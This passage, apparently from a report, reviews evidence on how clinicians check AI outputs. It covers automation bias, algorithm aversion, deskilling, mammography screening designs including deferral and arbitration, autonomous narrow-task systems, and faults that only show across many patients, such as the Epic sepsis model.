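Doctors given the original recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones. The flawed set contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the errors affected only those cases, they lowered accuracy on them by about 29 points, to roughly 60%.

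The trial gives good evidence that wrong advice misled trained doctors. Because both groups had access to ChatGPT, it can't show how well the doctors would have done without an LLM, or whether the course made them less likely to be misled. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that biased LLM answers often left doctors' diagnoses unchanged or made them worse, and that showing the model's reasoning did not help. Its estimate of the size of this effect was extremely imprecise.

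### Do doctors learn from a machine's mistakes?

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors who see an AI system sort patients wrongly start to watch it more closely, as a supervisor does with a resident who makes mistakes. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

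The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the doctors' average rating was 69.5 for the group labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the other.

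The doctors' treatment choices made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, against about 14 of the other 30, because more of them received the drug. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people tend to use a treatment where they expect it to work, which limits the evidence they see.

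In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was 0 for both. They had missed that the labels were false and that the drug didn't work.

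Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable at first, since the doctors knew nothing else about the patients and had no reason to think the system was untested. Doctors are also trained to work within established classifications and to challenge them only for a strong reason. That defence is less convincing for the ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Learning should also have been easier in the simpler setting of the experiment than in a clinic, where a doctor who sends a patient home may not hear what happened for weeks, if ever.

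### Do warnings help?

Hospitals could warn staff that an AI system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such warnings in three experiments with students and online volunteers, not clinicians. The participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all ten of which had the same 60:40 mix of cells.

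In the first experiment, people told beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those ten samples. The error rate was 20% among people told that 80% of recommendations were correct, and 29% among people given no accuracy information. Emphasising errors may work better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes lowered the error rate from about 30% to 17%.

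The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. It also tested everyone again after the researchers had switched the AI off:

| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at either stage | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. People who could do the task almost perfectly alone made about eight times as many errors with a faulty assistant. After the AI was turned off, unwarned participants kept making its mistake, while warned participants did not differ significantly from those who had never used it.

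Over 80% of participants in both AI groups said they had noticed errors, and those participants estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but still accepted many of its errors. Similarly, a radiologist can know a model's published error rate without being able to tell which of today's mammograms it has misread.

### Rejecting good advice

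Clinicians also reject correct advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that about 75% of studies of it have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and the opposite tendency. In the model of review, automation bias lowers *d* and algorithm aversion raises *f*.

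Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that doctors gained little from an LLM that outperformed them. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, the trial randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 therefore missed most of the possible gain, but the scores don't show why. Some may have rejected good advice, asked narrow questions, or not consulted GPT-4 on every case.

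A reviewer who becomes more sceptical may raise *d* and *f* together. That did not happen in the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, where informed participants made no more errors than the others on the samples the AI had labelled correctly. But those participants could check each label by looking at the cells. A doctor often can't check a faint shadow on a mammogram so easily, and a more sceptical doctor could dismiss more cancers.

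### People with AI, compared with either alone

Most single trials are small, so researchers have also pooled their results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human–AI systems.

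The researchers compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, combining them beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study:

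| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong on 27% of cases in both tasks. People corrected far more errors than they introduced on the bird task, but on hotel reviews they increased the total. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, review works best when the reviewer could do the task well without the AI, and worst when the hospital bought the AI because it outperforms its staff.

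*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies from clinical settings and reached a similar conclusion. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but the combination rarely achieved what the researchers call "full complementarity". Medical Economics quotes their finding that the teams did not outperform the AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, but inexperienced readers were also the most easily misled in the mammogram and aneurysm studies. AI therefore seems to affect inexperienced clinicians' performance the most, whether it is right or wrong.

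Clinicians in the studies that Liu and colleagues analysed gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgement first. But according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, doctors in a study by Xu and colleagues deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before judging for themselves. These findings can both be true, because deferring to a system that is usually right raises average accuracy but makes the system's remaining errors harder to catch.

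There is much less evidence on LLMs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without an LLM. In the two that measured diagnostic accuracy, clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether the LLM helped or harmed accuracy. Across two other studies, combined scores for diagnosis and treatment rose by 4.9 percentage points with an LLM, but the reviewers estimate that a new study in a different setting could find anything from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain.

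LLMs improved the quality of documents, but 26–36% of them had factual errors. Working with an LLM saved no time overall in the three studies that measured time. In studies with an AI-only group, clinicians with an LLM did not always do better than the LLM alone.

In all three analyses, adding a person didn't reliably improve on an AI system that was already better than the person. Some use this result to argue for removing the reviewer. The analyses also suggest that AI can help clinicians, though this is still uncertain for LLMs. About 85% of the results in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis came from decisions with fixed options, such as whether an image is normal. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), but this estimate was based on only 34 results and was not significantly different from zero.

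*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that trials of LLMs in diagnosis have mostly used written cases with all the facts supplied. These trials provide little evidence about whether a doctor would notice a test missing from a long treatment plan, although most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in LLMs' advice were omissions.

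Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the pooled results underestimate what people can do, because most experiments give them no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten included conditions that gave participants the right answer after each case. The person and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback (*g* = 0.12), and worse when they didn't (*g* = −0.17). The gap was wider among conditions with AI explanations (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

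None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and the estimates with feedback are too imprecise to rule out that there was no benefit. Feedback also did not keep the doctors who saw 60 outcomes from trusting false labels, perhaps because of the kind of feedback they received. A correct answer after each case shows whether the AI was right, but one patient's recovery does not show whether a label was right or a drug worked. Berger and colleagues accept that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. Clinicians often get such feedback, so their experience with a system may not teach them when to distrust it.

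### Why vigilance falls when errors are rare

Reviewers may also become less careful as an AI system improves. AHRQ describes automation complacency, in which people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. Time pressure and a heavy workload make people more likely to rely on these systems too much. Hospitals often introduce AI to reduce work, but checking every output thoroughly adds much of that work back.

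Suppose a doctor reviews 40 drafted notes a day and 1% contain a serious error. The doctor will review a note with such an error about every two and a half days. If the doctor catches half of these errors, they will go about five working days, or 200 notes, between catches. During that time, careful checking produces no visible benefit, and the doctor gets no feedback about the error they missed.

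The rarity of an AI system's errors may also make them harder to catch. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists were more likely to miss a target when it was rare. Checking an AI system is a different task, but it also involves searching for a rare target among many normal cases. Reliance on AI may grow even within a few minutes. In two of Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants followed the AI's wrong recommendations more often in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first.

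A less vigilant reviewer changes fewer outputs, and so corrects fewer errors but also adds fewer. If a system is wrong on 5% of 1,000 outputs, a reviewer with *d* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.005 would correct five of the 50 errors and add about five new ones. The hospital would have paid for 1,000 reviews, and the error rate would be about the same.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a commentary in *JAMA*, that people are prone to error and that their vigilance is too unreliable to keep AI safe. They want systems designed to support human review.

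The experiments on wrong advice can't show how far vigilance falls in ordinary use because their error rates were so high. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the later part of the mammogram study, three of six in the ChatGPT trial and ten of 60 in the tissue experiments. Clinicians who see one error in several hundred outputs might catch a smaller share than these participants did, though they may also know the system and their patients better. Measuring their vigilance would require inserting known errors into routine work, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers, with safeguards to stop the errors from reaching patients.

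### Losing the skill to check

Even a vigilant reviewer needs to know what a correct output looks like. Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after relying on a machine, could therefore weaken review over time. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who loses proficiency or confidence in reading scans without AI. It also notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. A doctor who uses an AI scribe may recall less of the consultation than one who writes the note, which would make it harder to notice that the note lists a blood test nobody ordered.

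According to Medical Economics, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues found that endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, lost skill after using AI during colonoscopies. If the decline persists when the AI is off, automation bias alone would not explain it, because the doctor then has no suggestion to follow.

However, it is difficult to establish deskilling by comparing doctors' unaided work before and after AI arrives. The later patients may have fewer abnormalities to find. Doctors may use the AI for some kinds of patient and work unaided on others, or they may have become busier. Detection could also fall because doctors used to the AI search less carefully without it, even though they still have the skill. In that case, a reminder or a few days' practice might restore their detection rate.

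A stronger test would randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare how both groups performed unaided on similar patients. Continuing the unaided period would show whether any loss was temporary. In the tissue experiments, which made a similar comparison on a small scale, unwarned participants did worse than people who had never used the AI. But they had practised for only minutes, so they had little skill to lose. They had probably learned the AI's mistaken rule, which is a separate risk for clinicians who work every day with a system that keeps making the same error.

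## How should a single AI output be checked?

One way to check an AI system's output is to show it to a clinician and ask for approval. A hospital can also choose when the clinician sees the output, which cases reach a clinician, and who settles a disagreement. Much of the best evidence on these choices comes from breast screening, where researchers have tested several designs on women attending routine appointments. They have tested other designs only on stored mammograms, so they know what the original radiologists decided but have to assume how those radiologists would have responded to the AI.

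### Choosing between one reader and two

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so their readings were not independent of it. This design reserves the second reading for the women most likely to have cancer, while a radiologist still reads every scan.

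In earlier results, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. Those figures leave out the cancers that screening missed. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted them in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026).

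| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI narrowly met that standard, with the upper limit just below 1.20. Because the interval includes 1, the 12% reduction that Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* could be due to chance.

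The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding roughly 75 more cancers at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Kristina Lång, who led the team, told Allegretto that they plan to study the next screening round. If the AI group then has fewer cancers than the control group, the AI was finding them earlier.

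The trial also can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the detection support. Lång's team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms to learn how it changes the way radiologists read.

The share of cancers that reach the cut-off score of 10 depends on the software version. In a Norwegian study of stored mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave a 10 to 93.5%. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader, even if the hospital keeps the same rule. The Capital Region of Denmark has sorted mammograms similarly in routine practice since November 2021, according to *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

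### Recording the radiologist's verdict first

Software can reduce automation bias by hiding the AI's verdict until the radiologist has recorded their own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes a study of such a system at 12 German screening sites. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious region. The radiologist then kept or changed their verdict.

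Among the 260,739 women screened with AI, radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 examinations. They accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every 160 women screened. Radiologists tend to miss rare targets, and an alert directs them to a small group of scans in which cancer is no longer rare. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later diagnoses could show how many of those women had cancer.

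With AI, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjusting for who read each examination and what the AI predicted. Recall rates were similar. The study involved real patients but was not randomised, and radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI.

The radiologists also had some information from the AI when they read the scans, because the software had already put a "normal" tag on the 59% it rated least suspicious. They spent a median of 16 seconds on the tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged scans may have been easier to read, or the tag may have made the radiologists less careful.

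The same approach could work outside radiology. A doctor seeing the breathless woman could record her own diagnosis before seeing an LLM's list. This takes longer, and in pooled studies clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together. But it protects the doctor's independent judgement, and the recorded diagnoses would let the hospital measure how often the doctor and the LLM are wrong on the same patients.

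### Sending disagreements to a third person

An AI system can also take the place of one of the two readers. In the most common design, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 systematic review, the AI and one radiologist each assess the scan, and another specialist decides when they disagree. If the radiologist doesn't see the AI's verdict first, neither verdict can influence the other. As with two radiologists, arbitration can't recover a cancer that both miss. The review also describes a version without an arbitrator, in which a positive verdict from either is enough for a recall, as in the Dutch programme.

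*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested a more cautious version in Scotland. The study kept both human readers and hid the AI's results until they had finished and any arbitration was over. Of 10,889 women, the AI then flagged 1,345 whom the readers had not recalled. Human arbitrators reviewed these scans again with the AI's marks and recalled 55 women. Eleven of them had cancer, in addition to the 106 women whose cancers routine reading had found. Arbitrators had already considered four of the 11 during routine reading and decided against a recall.

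The arbitrators had good reasons for dismissing many of the flags. In more than half of the dismissed cases, they compared the scan with an earlier mammogram and saw no notable change. A mark that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one. But de Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to find any cancers that the arbitrators dismissed.

This extra review added 6% to the reading work. The researchers also simulated a rule that skips the second radiologist when the AI agrees with the first that a woman needs no recall. Combined with the extra review, the rule would reduce reading by up to 31% and find 10.4% more cancers than routine reading. The 11 extra cancers were found in real patients, but the saving was simulated and assumes that the first radiologist would read just as carefully knowing that a colleague might not look afterwards.

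Another British study shows why a live test is needed. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that, on stored scans from 125,000 women, using AI as the second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000. But when the researchers ran the AI on 9,266 current cases in London, it at first exceeded the target recall rate. A UK trial now recruiting should give firmer evidence. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says it will include nearly 700,000 women and test whether most scans need only one specialist when AI assists.

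### Clearing low-risk scans without a human reader

The designs discussed so far have at least one radiologist read every scan, but a Spanish trial tested one that does not. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026) describes how an AI system classified some mammograms as low risk and reported them as normal, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the trial's abstract on cancer.fr, the French cancer institute's website, all 31,301 women also received standard double reading in parallel. The standard readers could still find a cancer in a scan that the AI had cleared.

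The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 with standard reading, but raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. Across the whole trial, that is roughly 30 more cancers and 220 more recalls. Clearing scans cannot detect cancers, so the gain must have come from the AI-supported reading of the remaining scans.

The German records help estimate what would happen if AI cleared scans without a radiologist reading them. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 of the 1,679 cancers among scans tagged "normal". They also recalled 1,885 women with tagged scans who did not have cancer. If nobody had read those scans, screening would have missed the 20 cancers and spared the 1,885 women further tests. Eisemann and colleagues simulated this and estimated that detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. The 20 cancers are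 a minimum, since they include only those that radiologists found, sometimes after a very quick look.

The number of missed cancers depends on how many scans the software clears without a radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored examinations. Sending radiologists only the scans that the AI rated high-risk could have reduced human reading by about 70%, but it would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

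### Deferring when the model is unsure

Under deferral, the system decides the cases in which it is confident and passes the others to a clinician. Suppose an image model scores 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and 100 of the patients have it. The hospital sets two thresholds. The software reports "no pneumonia" if the score is below 0.05 and "pneumonia" if it is above 0.95. A doctor reads everything in between, including the breathless woman's X-ray, which scored 0.27. In this invented example, the scores fall as follows:

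| Score | X-rays | With pneumonia | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 600 | 6 | Software |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 345 | 41 | Doctor |
| Above 0.95 | 55 | 53 | Software |

This example assumes that the doctor finds 90% of pneumonias and wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in 5% of the other patients. Of the 345 deferred X-rays, the doctor misses four pneumonias and raises 15 false alarms. On the other 655, the software misses six pneumonias and raises two false alarms. Together they miss 10 pneumonias and raise 17 false alarms. A doctor reading all 1,000 X-rays would also miss 10 but would raise 45 false alarms. In this calculation, deferral is more accurate and spares the doctor almost two-thirds of the reading. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because X-rays that are hard for the software are often hard for the doctor too.

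No doctor reads the six X-rays with pneumonia that the software cleared, although a doctor would have caught about five of them. The hospital could lower the threshold to 0.01. If 250 of the 600 X-rays score between 0.01 and 0.05, and four of those 250 show pneumonia, the doctor would read 595 X-rays instead of 345 and would probably catch most of the four.

But suppose one of the other two patients has a small pneumonia hidden behind the heart, and the model gives that X-ray a score of 0.002, which neither threshold flags. The rule uses the model's score to decide whether to trust that same score, so it catches a mistake only when the model's confidence is low. A shortcut, such as the side markers in the COVID-19 experiments, can easily cause a high-confidence mistake.

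A confident miss also occurred when Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested deferral on 41,469 stored Dutch mammograms, as RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes. They used half the data to set the thresholds and half to test them. Besides the probability of cancer, the system calculated its uncertainty, using a measure called entropy. For a yes-or-no question, this is

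entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The uncertainty is 1 when the probability *p* is 0.5, and about 0.08 when *p* is 0.01. If the uncertainty was low, the AI's decision stood, whether to clear the woman or to recall her. Otherwise, two radiologists read the scan.

Under the rule, the AI would have decided 38% of cases alone. Screening would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations instead of 6.7, with almost the same recall rate. The AI separated cancers from normal scans much better when it was certain (AUC 0.96) than when it was not (0.87), so its uncertainty was informative. Two of the women with cancer whom the AI alone would have cleared had uncertainties of 0.86 and 0.98, and the rule would have sent both to radiologists.

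A third woman, aged 52, had an early cancer visible as calcifications. The AI would have cleared her with an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. This was the only cancer found at screening that the rule would have missed. The first radiologist also scored the breast as normal, but the second found it suspicious, and arbitration led to a recall.

The AI alone would have made about 19% of the recalls. Verboom suggests that women may find the use of AI more acceptable if radiologists also review its recalls, since most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

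An earlier study, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, also tested deferral on stored scans, and added alerts for scans that the AI found highly suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results on one set of scans:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Deferral with alerts | 89.8% | 94.4% |

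In the simulation, the combination did better than either alone, but that result depends on an assumption about how radiologists would respond to the alerts. In the live German study, which used a later version of the software, radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts.

### A semi-autonomous prostate scan

A hospital can also let the AI decide alone only when it is confident that a patient does not have the disease. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a design like this for prostate MRI. The AI receives the scan and relevant clinical information. If it is highly confident that there is no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. Radiologists review the less confident negatives and every likely cancer.

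Shojaei and colleagues add several ways for people to intervene. Staff can send a scan to a radiologist if the image is poor or does not seem to match the output. A case can also go back to a radiologist if new clinical information raises suspicion. Urologists and pathologists can report results that conflict with the AI's, and radiologists can check a random sample of the scans it cleared. The researchers argue that having an expert review every scan would defeat the purpose of the system. Their paper is a legal analysis of European rules, and they did not test the design on patients or stored scans.

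An override works only if somebody has a reason to use it. A technician may notice a blurred scan, but when the system misses a disease on a clear scan with high confidence, nobody has a reason to look. Random checks help individual patients only a little. In the pneumonia example, if a doctor checked 30 of the 600 cleared X-rays, the chance of finding at least one of the six missed pneumonias would be about 27%. Random checks are more useful for estimating how often the system makes such mistakes.

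### Checking drafts and AI-led interviews

An LLM's draft contains many claims, and a clinician could approve a note that is mostly right but has one invented blood test. One remedy for invented facts is to link each claim to its source in the patient's record or the recording of the consultation. The clinician can then click on "blood test ordered" and see the words that support it, or find that there are none.

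A link can also give false reassurance, as cited sources seemed to do in the trial with 46 physicians. A clinician therefore has to check that the linked passage supports the claim, including the dose, the date and any negation.

To reveal omissions, the software has to highlight the parts of the record that the draft did not use. If the breathless woman mentioned swollen ankles and the note left them out, the software would highlight her words in the transcript.

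A second model can look for other omissions. It should produce its own plan from the same record, without access to the first model's answer. Software can then show the clinician where the two plans differ, such as a blood test for heart failure that appears in only one. The clinician still decides, but has a specific question to answer instead of a whole plan to approve. Models share many errors, so agreement between them is not a good reason to skip the clinician's review.

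Both checks become more important when an AI system interviews the patient. The system could ask the questions, write a summary and propose a diagnosis and plan, with a doctor approving any advice before the patient receives it. The doctor then depends on the system for the facts as well as the conclusion. If the system never asked about the woman's ankles, neither a linked summary nor a second model reading the same transcript can supply the answer.

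A doctor reviewing such an interview could read the patient's answers and write down a provisional diagnosis and any questions that still need asking before opening the AI's plan. The doctor also needs a way to contact the patient before deciding. This takes longer than approving a summary, so a fair test should measure both the time spent on follow-up questions and how many of the AI's errors the doctor corrects.

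### Autonomous use within a narrow task

Some software already gives patients a result that no doctor has reviewed. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. Its task is narrow, and after a false positive, a specialist normally examines the patient before any treatment. A false negative is harder to catch, because the patient may not return for a year.

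Chest X-rays are a harder case because they can show so many diseases. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* pooled studies in which AI sorted X-rays without a radiologist. On average it handled 42.3% of them alone, and its sensitivity was 97.8%. Published sensitivities for radiologists range from 53.6% to 95.5%, but they depend heavily on the radiologist's experience and the disease, so they can't be compared directly with the AI's.

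The share that the AI handled alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, depending largely on whether the patients came from the general population or from a group more likely to be ill. A hospital therefore can't assume its own share will be close to the average. It also has to decide what "normal" covers. A system that looks only for pneumonia can safely report that it found none, but if it reports the whole X-ray as normal, nobody will look for a broken rib or a lung nodule.

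## Which faults show only across many cases?

Some faults appear only as a pattern across many patients, so a clinician can miss them even when reviewing every output. A doctor who corrects a wrong risk score usually can't tell whether it was a chance mistake or the tenth of its kind that week. When AI reports chest X-rays without a radiologist, nobody sees the individual mistakes either.

### Small groups and rare faults

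Suppose 2% of patients have an uncommon condition, and a risk score is wrong for 20% of them and for 1% of everyone else. The overall error rate is about 1.4%, and errors in the small group account for only 0.4 percentage points of it (0.02 × 20%). A hospital that tracks only the overall rate could easily accept it.

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would see an error in this group about once every 12 or 13 working days, along with more than twice as many errors in other patients over the same period. Across 10,000 patients, however, the group would have 200 members and 40 errors, whereas a 1% error rate would produce two. Anyone who sorted the errors by condition would notice the difference.

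Rare faults are hard to find for another reason. If a fault affects one patient in 2,000 at random, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* patients is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^*n*

The chance of seeing the fault at least once reaches 95% after about 6,000 cases, a number that can be estimated by dividing 3 by the fault's rate. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need 300 working days to see that many, and would have to recognise the fault the first time it appeared. In a trial with 1,000 patients, there is a 61% chance that the fault would not occur at all.

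### One fault, many patients

If 100 doctors each see 100 patients, one doctor's bad habit affects at most 100 people. If one AI system assesses all 10,000 patients, a single fault can affect every patient to whom it applies. The number of errors among *n* patients, each with an error probability of *p*, has a variance of

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between errors on two different patients, not between two judges' errors on the same patient. The part before the bracket is the variance when errors are uncorrelated. The bracket accounts for the correlation between the error on each patient and the errors on the other *n* − 1.

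With 10,000 patients and a 1% error rate, the expected number of errors is 100, whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are unrelated, the standard deviation is about 10, so the total will usually fall between 80 and 120. A correlation of only 0.01 between errors in different patients raises the standard deviation to about 100.

An update with a 50% chance of being faulty would produce roughly this correlation. Suppose the good version makes no errors and the faulty one is wrong on 2% of patients. The average error rate is still 1%, but there will be either no errors or about 200 among the 10,000 patients.

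For simplicity, the formula uses the same correlation for every pair of patients. Doctors who follow the same mistaken guideline can also cause clustered harm. However, when the fault is in shared software, correcting it can stop the error everywhere at once.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a sepsis risk score in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model had fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so these hospitals were all exposed to the same faults.

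In 2021, researchers published a test of the model at a large academic hospital. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, its AUC was 0.63, it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and it generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. A doctor on the ward could not easily have discovered this. A missed patient produces no alert to review, and a doctor who recognises sepsis without an alert can't tell whether the model misses a tenth of cases or most of them.

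*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, and it outperformed the first version at all four. The researchers suggest the first version did poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Such an order often means a doctor already suspects an infection.

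| Health system | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At Michigan, a threshold of 14 would catch 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis, and Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than that. The analysis excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the threshold of 14 would catch only about 42% of the total.

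In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one, even though its fault had been published.

### Testing before the system affects care

A hospital can first run a system on its own past records. For a risk score, staff measure the AUC, the calibration, the share of cases caught at the proposed threshold and the number of alerts per day. If a result falls below a minimum that the hospital set beforehand, it can change the threshold, ask the developer to recalibrate the model, or decide not to use it. Testing on past records can overstate a model's performance if they include information that staff entered after the prediction would have been made.

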